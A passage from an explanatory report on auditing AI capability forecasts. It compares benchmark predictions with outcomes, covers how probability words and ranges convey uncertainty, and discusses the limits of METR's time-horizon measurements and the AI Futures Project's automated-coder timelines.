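The last step is to compare the forecasters with a rule that needs no expertise, such as assuming no change or continuing the recent trend. The auditor should choose this rule in advance too, because there are several ways to continue a trend. The best score on FrontierMath was 19% in April 2025 and about 41% at the end of that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts it at 94% by September 2026. The two periods are about equally long, so one can simply repeat the first:

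| Rule | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change after the end of 2025 | 41% |
| Add the same number of percentage points again | 62% |
| Multiply the odds by the same factor again | 67% |
| Multiply the odds at the slower rate implied by an earlier score of 24% for OpenAI's o3 model | 54% |
| Actual score | 94% |

All four rules fell well short. A forecaster who undershot in 2026 may therefore have extrapolated perfectly well and still missed an acceleration.

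### What ten outcomes can show

Suppose a forecaster gave ten events a 10% chance each, and four of them happened. If the events were independent, the chance of exactly *k* happening would be:

C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events out of ten. This gives 34.9% for none, 38.7% for one, 19.4% for two and 5.7% for three, which leaves about 1.3% for four or more. An auditor could reasonably conclude that her probabilities were too low.

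Now suppose the events all depend on whether progress is fast. She gave fast progress a 25% chance, and thought each event would have a 40% chance if progress was fast and no chance otherwise. Each event still has a 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% chance overall. But if progress is fast, four or more will happen 62% of the time, so the overall chance of four or more is 0.25 × 62%, or about 15%, which is twelve times the earlier figure. She may have been well calibrated, and progress may simply have turned out to be fast.

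Forecasts about ten AI benchmarks in one year are therefore closer to one observation than to ten. An auditor learns more from forecasts made in different years, or from the same people's forecasts about other subjects.

### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covered several subjects, and by mid-2025 outcomes had settled 38 of its 172 questions. The results came out in September 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI achieved:

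| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four outcomes. If these outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Those numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because all four outcomes depended on the same wave of progress.

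Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them the more accurate group on AI but the less accurate one on climate. Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

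Individual forecasters also failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the trend would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have missed the olympiad medal, and it can beat forecasters on average and still fail on the few questions a safety team cares about most.

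The same bias appeared in an earlier contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores with the results from 2021 to 2023. Scores on tests such as MATH landed in "the far right tail" of the distributions that experts and superforecasters had given, and the superforecasters missed by the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

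### A group that expected fast progress

The people in the survey that Epoch audited were unusually bullish. Half of them expected that by 2030 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts for 2025 were much closer:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (a human expert baseline scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
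| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of these people had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, so their success may reflect who signed up. Within the group, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could be due to chance. Whether someone forecasts rapid change over decades seems to be a poor guide to how accurate they are over a single year.

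Forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were off. Some forecasters said only that the test looked hard, without extrapolating its past scores. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The second group was forecasting what developers would report as much as what their models could do, which a clearer question could have prevented.

The survey behind the revenue forecast gave people an outdated total of $4.7 billion. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which closes only about a fifth of the gap between the forecast and the actual revenue. Most of the error came from not expecting revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

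### A capability that had already arrived

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how language models might help people make biological weapons. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters several questions, including when an AI model would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. The Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

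This mistake was more about what AI could already do than about the future. A forecaster who is wrong about what AI can do today will usually be wrong about 2030 too, and better calibration training won't help much. The easiest remedy is to run the test on the best available models before asking anyone when a model will pass it, and again just before publication.

### LEAP's forecasts and the events of 2026

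In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, experts and members of the public forecast the best score AI would reach on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 75% among the experts and 50% among the public. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. AI passed 90% more than four years before the end of 2030.

Other LEAP forecasts became outdated even faster. The spring 2026 survey asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR's time horizon. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that reached 3.1 hours. That was already most of the increase the median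 expert expected by the end of the year.

The median expert forecast a top score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026. That was probably too low, since GPT-5.2 scored 33%, but the test had too few problems to show by how much. A reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. A model that solves a third of such problems in the long run would solve between two and eight out of 15 about 95% of the time, for a score between 13% and 53%.

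Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, scored the forecasts of several groups, along with his own, in October 2026. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Such delays also help explain the poor results in the AI Forecast Ledger, where a prediction that comes true a few months late counts as a miss.

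Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, so he was more than three years too slow by his own projections. Three of the five outcomes he formally forecast fell within his intervals, and two were far above them. LEAP asks panelists for their 25th and 75th percentiles. If those were his intervals, they should contain only half the outcomes, so three out of five is about right. Even with 80% intervals, a calibrated person would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. The number of misses is less worrying than their size and the fact that both forecasts were too low.

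Todd gives two reasons for them. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

### The Millennium Prize question

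In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about how fluids move. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. He had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

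But the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no" under LEAP's criteria. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so it can't recognise this one before late 2028. The only earlier prize took more than seven years, and a similar delay would make even the 2030 question resolve "no". Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If Todd's 7% was his answer to LEAP's question, as the date suggests, its Brier score will be 0.005, which is excellent.

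An auditor should keep that score and report separately that AI seems to have solved a problem much sooner than most people expected. But low forecasts shouldn't all be read as doubt about AI, since many of the panelists who gave them cited the two-year rule.

The December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey of researchers avoids this difficulty. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, that estimate was about 28 years too late.

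### How much the panel changed its mind

LEAP's eighth survey, in spring 2026, repeated a question from the first about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The scale runs from 5, for an invention such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to 10, for something comparable to the rise of humans. Level 8 covers electricity and the car. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

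These revisions are small after such large surprises. They may still be reasonable, because a panelist can think that benchmark scores have little bearing on how much society changes. A long run of revisions in the same direction would be suspicious, because if forecasters used all the information they had, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. One rise is compatible with that, but rises in every survey for several years would suggest that the panel keeps reacting too little to new information.

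### Too slow or too narrow

A range can miss the outcome because its centre is in the wrong place or because it is too narrow, and the two faults need different corrections. The percentiles that the auditor recorded help to separate them. For forecasters whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, the outcomes would fall as follows:

| Forecasters | Below their 10th percentile | Between the two | Above their 90th percentile |
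|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Centred correctly, but with ranges half as wide as they should be | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| With ranges of the right width, but centred one standard deviation too low | 1% | 60% | 39% |

On AI benchmarks, the record looks more like the last row. Steinhardt's contest, the tournament and LEAP all had results that came in higher than forecast. The main exceptions were the bullish forecasters in the survey, who were right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Across all subjects, the errors go in both directions, since people expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture. This suggests that forecasters' ranges are too narrow in general, and that forecasters also tend to underestimate progress on AI tests.

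A team that finds such a bias in its own forecasts should move the whole range earlier instead of just widening it. But it shouldn't do this automatically, because most of these benchmarks come from the same few years of rapid progress, and forecasters who have already adjusted, as Todd says he has, could overshoot if they adjust again.

### From capability to harm

If people underestimate what AI can do, it seems natural to assume that they underestimate the harm it will cause. The best test so far found the opposite. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial with 153 novices who spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A random half could use the internet, and the rest could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet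 Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people beforehand how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. Only about five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. It does rule out the forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so this could be chance.

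By the time of the trial, a model could match top virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but models did not measurably help beginners in the lab. Forecasters had underestimated how well models would do on the questions and overestimated how much they would help beginners. Such errors can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 20% chance of arriving this year and thinks it would add one percentage point to the annual risk of an epidemic, an expected increase of 0.2 points. If the capability does arrive but adds only 0.2 points, her estimate of the total was right even though she was wrong about both the capability and its effect. An audit should therefore score forecasts of capability, practical help and harm separately.

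The biological-risk study shows how uncertain the last step is. Its median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test, which it had already done. Yet in the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two samples may have differed, and developers' safeguards may have lowered the risk. The experts may also never have believed the test mattered as much as their conditional answers implied.

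Sixty-five people replied again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They also expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. I would not put much weight on those figures, because people have often underestimated the next generation of models.

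Forecasts of AI's other effects have had mixed results. Respondents to the survey that Epoch audited gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did. But that rating reflects what a model could help someone do, not actual harm. The respondents also overestimated public concern about technology threefold. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

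### When no outcome will arrive in time

Waiting for outcomes hardly helps to check forecasts of the rarest harms. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be 97% if the true risk were 0.3% a year and 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely favour the lower estimate.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another. In reciprocal scoring, an organiser randomly divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median answer. If one team's median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 3% and someone on the other team predicted 10%, she learns within days that her prediction was 7 percentage points too high. She can't see the other team's work, so her best strategy should be to think the question through, as she expects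 them to do.

That reasoning fails if the teams collude or if everybody settles on an obvious number. Forecasters who all write 5% without thinking get a perfect score. The organiser has to keep the teams apart and make effort worthwhile, and even then any error the teams share remains. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster had privately given AI a 50% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, while expecting the other team to say 2.3%. If she was right about the other team, reporting 50% would have given her a squared error of 0.23, while reporting 2.3% would have given her zero. Reciprocal scoring can discourage careless answers, but it also penalises forecasters whose honest answers would expose the group's bias.

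Karger and colleagues treat reciprocal scores as a silver standard, to use alongside outcomes where these exist. They suggest attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range one, and report that reciprocal and outcome-based scores are highly correlated in the short run. It is unknown whether this correlation holds for questions that take decades to resolve, which are the ones people need the method for.

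Consistency checks compare a forecaster's probabilities with each other, so they need neither a second team nor a known outcome. If a forecaster gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance overall and a 1.5% chance if a certain capability arrives, she can give that capability at most a 20% chance, because 20% × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. If she says 60%, at least one of her numbers is wrong, though the check can't show which. Passing the check is little evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because someone who gives every AI risk a probability of zero also passes.

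Early indicators provide real outcomes to check forecasts against, and Karger and colleagues recommend choosing several that correlate strongly with the distant event but weakly with each other. A coding benchmark, a laboratory trial and a count of real attacks would together give more information than five coding benchmarks, which would mostly repeat each other. It is hard to know, however, whether an indicator is related to the harm. The virology test, for example, looked like a good indicator until the laboratory trial made that less clear.

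In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk, so skill at forecasting indicators doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust either. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

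## Stating wide uncertainty in words, numbers and ranges

The superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 9% are medians, so neither figure shows how much each group's members disagreed or how much evidence they had. Anyone reporting a forecast has to decide how much of this information to include, which depends largely on the format.

One forecast from August 2026 can illustrate the choices. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, and it concerns the arrival of an "automated coder". This is an AI system so capable that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave their own dates. Here are Halstead's in several formats, with an invented story as the scenario:

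| Format | Halstead's forecast | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Probability word | Likely by January 2030 | Whether "likely" means 55% or 90% |
| Single probability | 60% by January 2030 | The chance by any other date |
| Single date | January 2029 (median) | How much earlier or later it could be |
| Range | January 2027 to January 2050 (80% credible interval) | Which part of the range is most likely |
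| Distribution | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035, 90% by January 2050 | Why it might come early or late |
| Scenario | A story in which a company automates its coding during 2029 | How likely the story is |

The distribution is the most useful format for planning, because a reader can get the median and the range from it but can't recover the distribution from either. It also fits on one line. A busy reader may want one number first, which should be the one their decision depends on.

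### Probability words

Many official bodies use words with fixed meanings. US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, from 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale:

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
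| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Halstead's 60% is "likely" on the intelligence scale but only "more likely than not" on the IPCC's (an extra term that the table omits). The IPCC's bands also overlap, so "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" all correctly describe an event with a 0.5% chance. Neither scale works well for AI catastrophes, because the intelligence scale doesn't go below 1% and the IPCC's lowest band covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million.

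Readers who don't have the table in front of them supply their own meanings. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, gives an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were favourable. Even people who agree on a phrase may mean different things by it. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

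Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports that used terms such as "very likely". People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than it should and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Adding the numerical range to the sentence brought their readings closer to the official meanings.

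Where the numbers appear makes a big difference. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the intelligence scale on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time with no explanation, and 66% of the time with the range in brackets after each term. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term, didn't help much. Writers who use probability words should therefore put the numbers beside them every time, because a glossary at the front of a report will probably do little. Even with the range in brackets, about a third of interpretations didn't match the official range, which is a good reason to consider leaving out the words.

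### How much rounding costs

Putting a probability into words also rounds it. Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament to match common ways of expressing uncertainty. Phrases such as "we assess" divide the probability scale into two bins, since they indicate only that something is more likely than not. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide it into three when people use them to mean likelihood, and the intelligence scale divides it into seven. Rounding to two, three or seven bins made the forecasts consistently less accurate.

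In the tournament, the information lost by rounding hurt scores more than any correction of overconfidence helped them. Overconfident forecasters say 98% when they should say 85%, so rounding to a less extreme figure could improve their scores. The net loss from rounding held for a broad range of forecasters and did not depend on extreme forecasts, short deadlines or the choice of scoring rule.

The Brier score gives an idea of the size of the loss. Rounding a belief of *q* to *r* adds (*r* − *q*)² to the expected score. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which gives an expected score of 1/6, or 0.167. If an editor sorts them into *n* equal bins and replaces each with the middle of its bin, the average penalty is 1/(12*n*²):

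| Bins | Average penalty | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.009 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 0.002 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5% |

These figures are idealised and don't come from the tournament. Real forecasts are often near 0% or 100%, where coarse bins reduce accuracy more. With two bins, a forecast of 2% becomes 25%, which adds a penalty of 0.053.

The usual argument against numbers is that they look more precise than the evidence allows. In an intelligence textbook quoted by Friedman and colleagues, Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council similarly said in 2007 that precise numbers would imply more rigour than it intended. In the tournament, forecasters' finer distinctions did carry information about political events that resolved within months. This doesn't show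 that anyone can tell a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2050 from a 7% chance, and the disagreements among experts suggest that nobody can.

If a forecaster would accept anything from 2% to 15%, writing "about 6%, and anything from 2% to 15% would be reasonable" is more honest and informative than writing "unlikely". A sensible compromise is to keep the exact figure on file for scoring and publish a rounded one. For probabilities between 10% and 90%, rounding to the nearest ten points loses very little, as the last row of the table indicates. Smaller probabilities need rounding by ratio, because 0.3% rounds to zero as a whole percentage, while "about 1 in 300" stays close to the original figure.

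### Likelihood and confidence

A probability describes how likely an event is, while confidence, as intelligence analysts use the term, describes how good the basis for that probability is. An evaluator who has seen only one test might give a 50% probability that a model will cross a threshold, but she would have much less confidence in that estimate than in a 50% probability that a fair coin will land heads.

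People easily confuse confidence with likelihood. Friedman and colleagues cite the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which included a scale of probability words but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence", and the National Security Agency "moderate confidence", that President Putin aimed to help Donald Trump win. A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought this less likely or thought the sources weaker. To avoid this confusion, Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC bases its confidence levels on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and treats likelihood separately.

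Nobody can score a confidence level, so it is more useful to state how far the probability could move. The evaluator could write, "We give this 50%. We have results from only one test, and we expect next month's test to move our estimate to about 20% or about 80%." If three such tests in a row move her estimate by only two points, her readers will know she was more certain than she claimed. In its report on Anthropic, METR kept likelihood and confidence apart by describing the state of its evidence separately from its conclusion.

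### A measured range: METR's time horizon

A range can come from measurement instead of judgment. The most prominent example for AI is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. It then has the AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is:

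ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*(ln *h* − ln *t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

The interval comes from bootstrapping. A computer draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval should therefore allow for the suite happening to contain unusually hard tasks.

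| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical earlier models | varies | about half to twice the estimate | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |

The intervals have widened because the suite has few long tasks. When a model passes nearly every task, the results give little indication of where it would start to fail, so the upper ends of the intervals have stretched the most. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), admitted having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In May, METR warned that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

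Two models can differ in capability even if their intervals overlap. Both are tested on the same tasks, so an easy suite raises both horizons, and the uncertainty about the difference between them is smaller than the separate intervals suggest. That uncertainty is still too large for it to matter whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the last one's.

### What the time horizon interval leaves out

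METR's interval is a confidence interval. It shows how much the estimate would vary with a different draw of similar tasks, which is not the same as a range that contains the truth with 95% probability. Anyone who wants a credible interval has to add the errors that redrawing tasks cannot reveal:

| Source of error | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Each human time rests on few attempts, or on a guess | Intervals 14% wider |
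| All human times are too high or too low by as much as people typically differ | Horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| METR ignores failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer if it counted them |
| Tasks longer than eight hours count at full length | 50% horizons 10–15% shorter with a cap |
| Work outside software may be harder for AI | Horizons 40–100 times shorter for visual computer use |

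The first three estimates come from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the fourth from a March note by METR (2026), and the last from METR's January list of limitations. The largest error in human times would put Opus 4.5's horizon at about 2 hours or about 11 hours, before accounting for the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite, the new figures generally fell within the old intervals. That is reassuring, but the two suites share many tasks.

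Time horizon estimates also assume a shape for the curve relating task length to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. "The time horizon grew tenfold" can therefore describe very different amounts of progress.

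Such assumptions distort horizon estimates most at high success rates. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*), so it depends on *b*, the slope of a curve that METR fits to all the tasks at once. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon (*h*) of 4 hours and *b* is 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour. A new version does better only on very long tasks, which flattens the curve, raising *h* to 6 hours and lowering *b* to 0.6. Its 80% horizon drops to 36 minutes, even though it got no worse at any task. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

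The growth rate is far more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the trend. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, overestimating or underestimating the horizons by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a milestone by only about five months. It is still uncertain whether growth will stay exponential. According to METR's list of limitations, changing one assumption about future doublings can move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

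Forecasts of a measured quantity also have to allow for measurement error. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and the forecast already felt much too conservative. The forecast's 60% range spans a factor of 2.7, but measurement error alone gives a factor of about 3 if we fit a lognormal curve to the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon. Cotra's range would therefore have been a little narrow even for someone who knew exactly how fast AI would improve.

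METR also warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours, or that it has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and are graded automatically.

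*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents an updated set of measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A wider interval around a single time horizon would not show readers the gap between performance on tasks that a computer can grade and tasks that require judgment. Reporting separate results for the two kinds of task would be clearer.

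### A judged range: the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's forecasts combine a mathematical model with its authors' judgment. In August 2026, they gave these dates for an automated coder:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
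| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians lie within 26 months of each other, but the probabilities in the last column differ widely. Kokotajlo saw only a 10% chance that the milestone would not be reached by April 2030, while Lifland thought the chance was close to even. A report that gave only the medians would hide this difference.

The authors used three methods. They extrapolated METR's time horizon, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They trust uplift most, and its simplest version is easy to reproduce. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift of an automated coder and *d* is the time in which (*U* − 1) doubles, the wait is:

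*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to November 2027. Keeping the 5-month doubling time but starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest possible, moves it to spring 2030. Readers would learn more from these three dates than from the range alone, because they could see which input to argue about.

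All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for every method, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland and Halstead instead made their final forecasts less confident than the model's. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns". Publishing the figures from before and after such an adjustment, as the group did, lets readers separate the model's output from the author's judgment.

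The forecasts also assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group settled on this condition in August. Before then, it had not made clear whether it was forecasting what will happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The condition is reasonable, but a reader who needs an unconditional forecast has to adjust for the chance of a slowdown. For example, if a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance, the overall probability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

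AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a good deal. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). After METR published its report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown.

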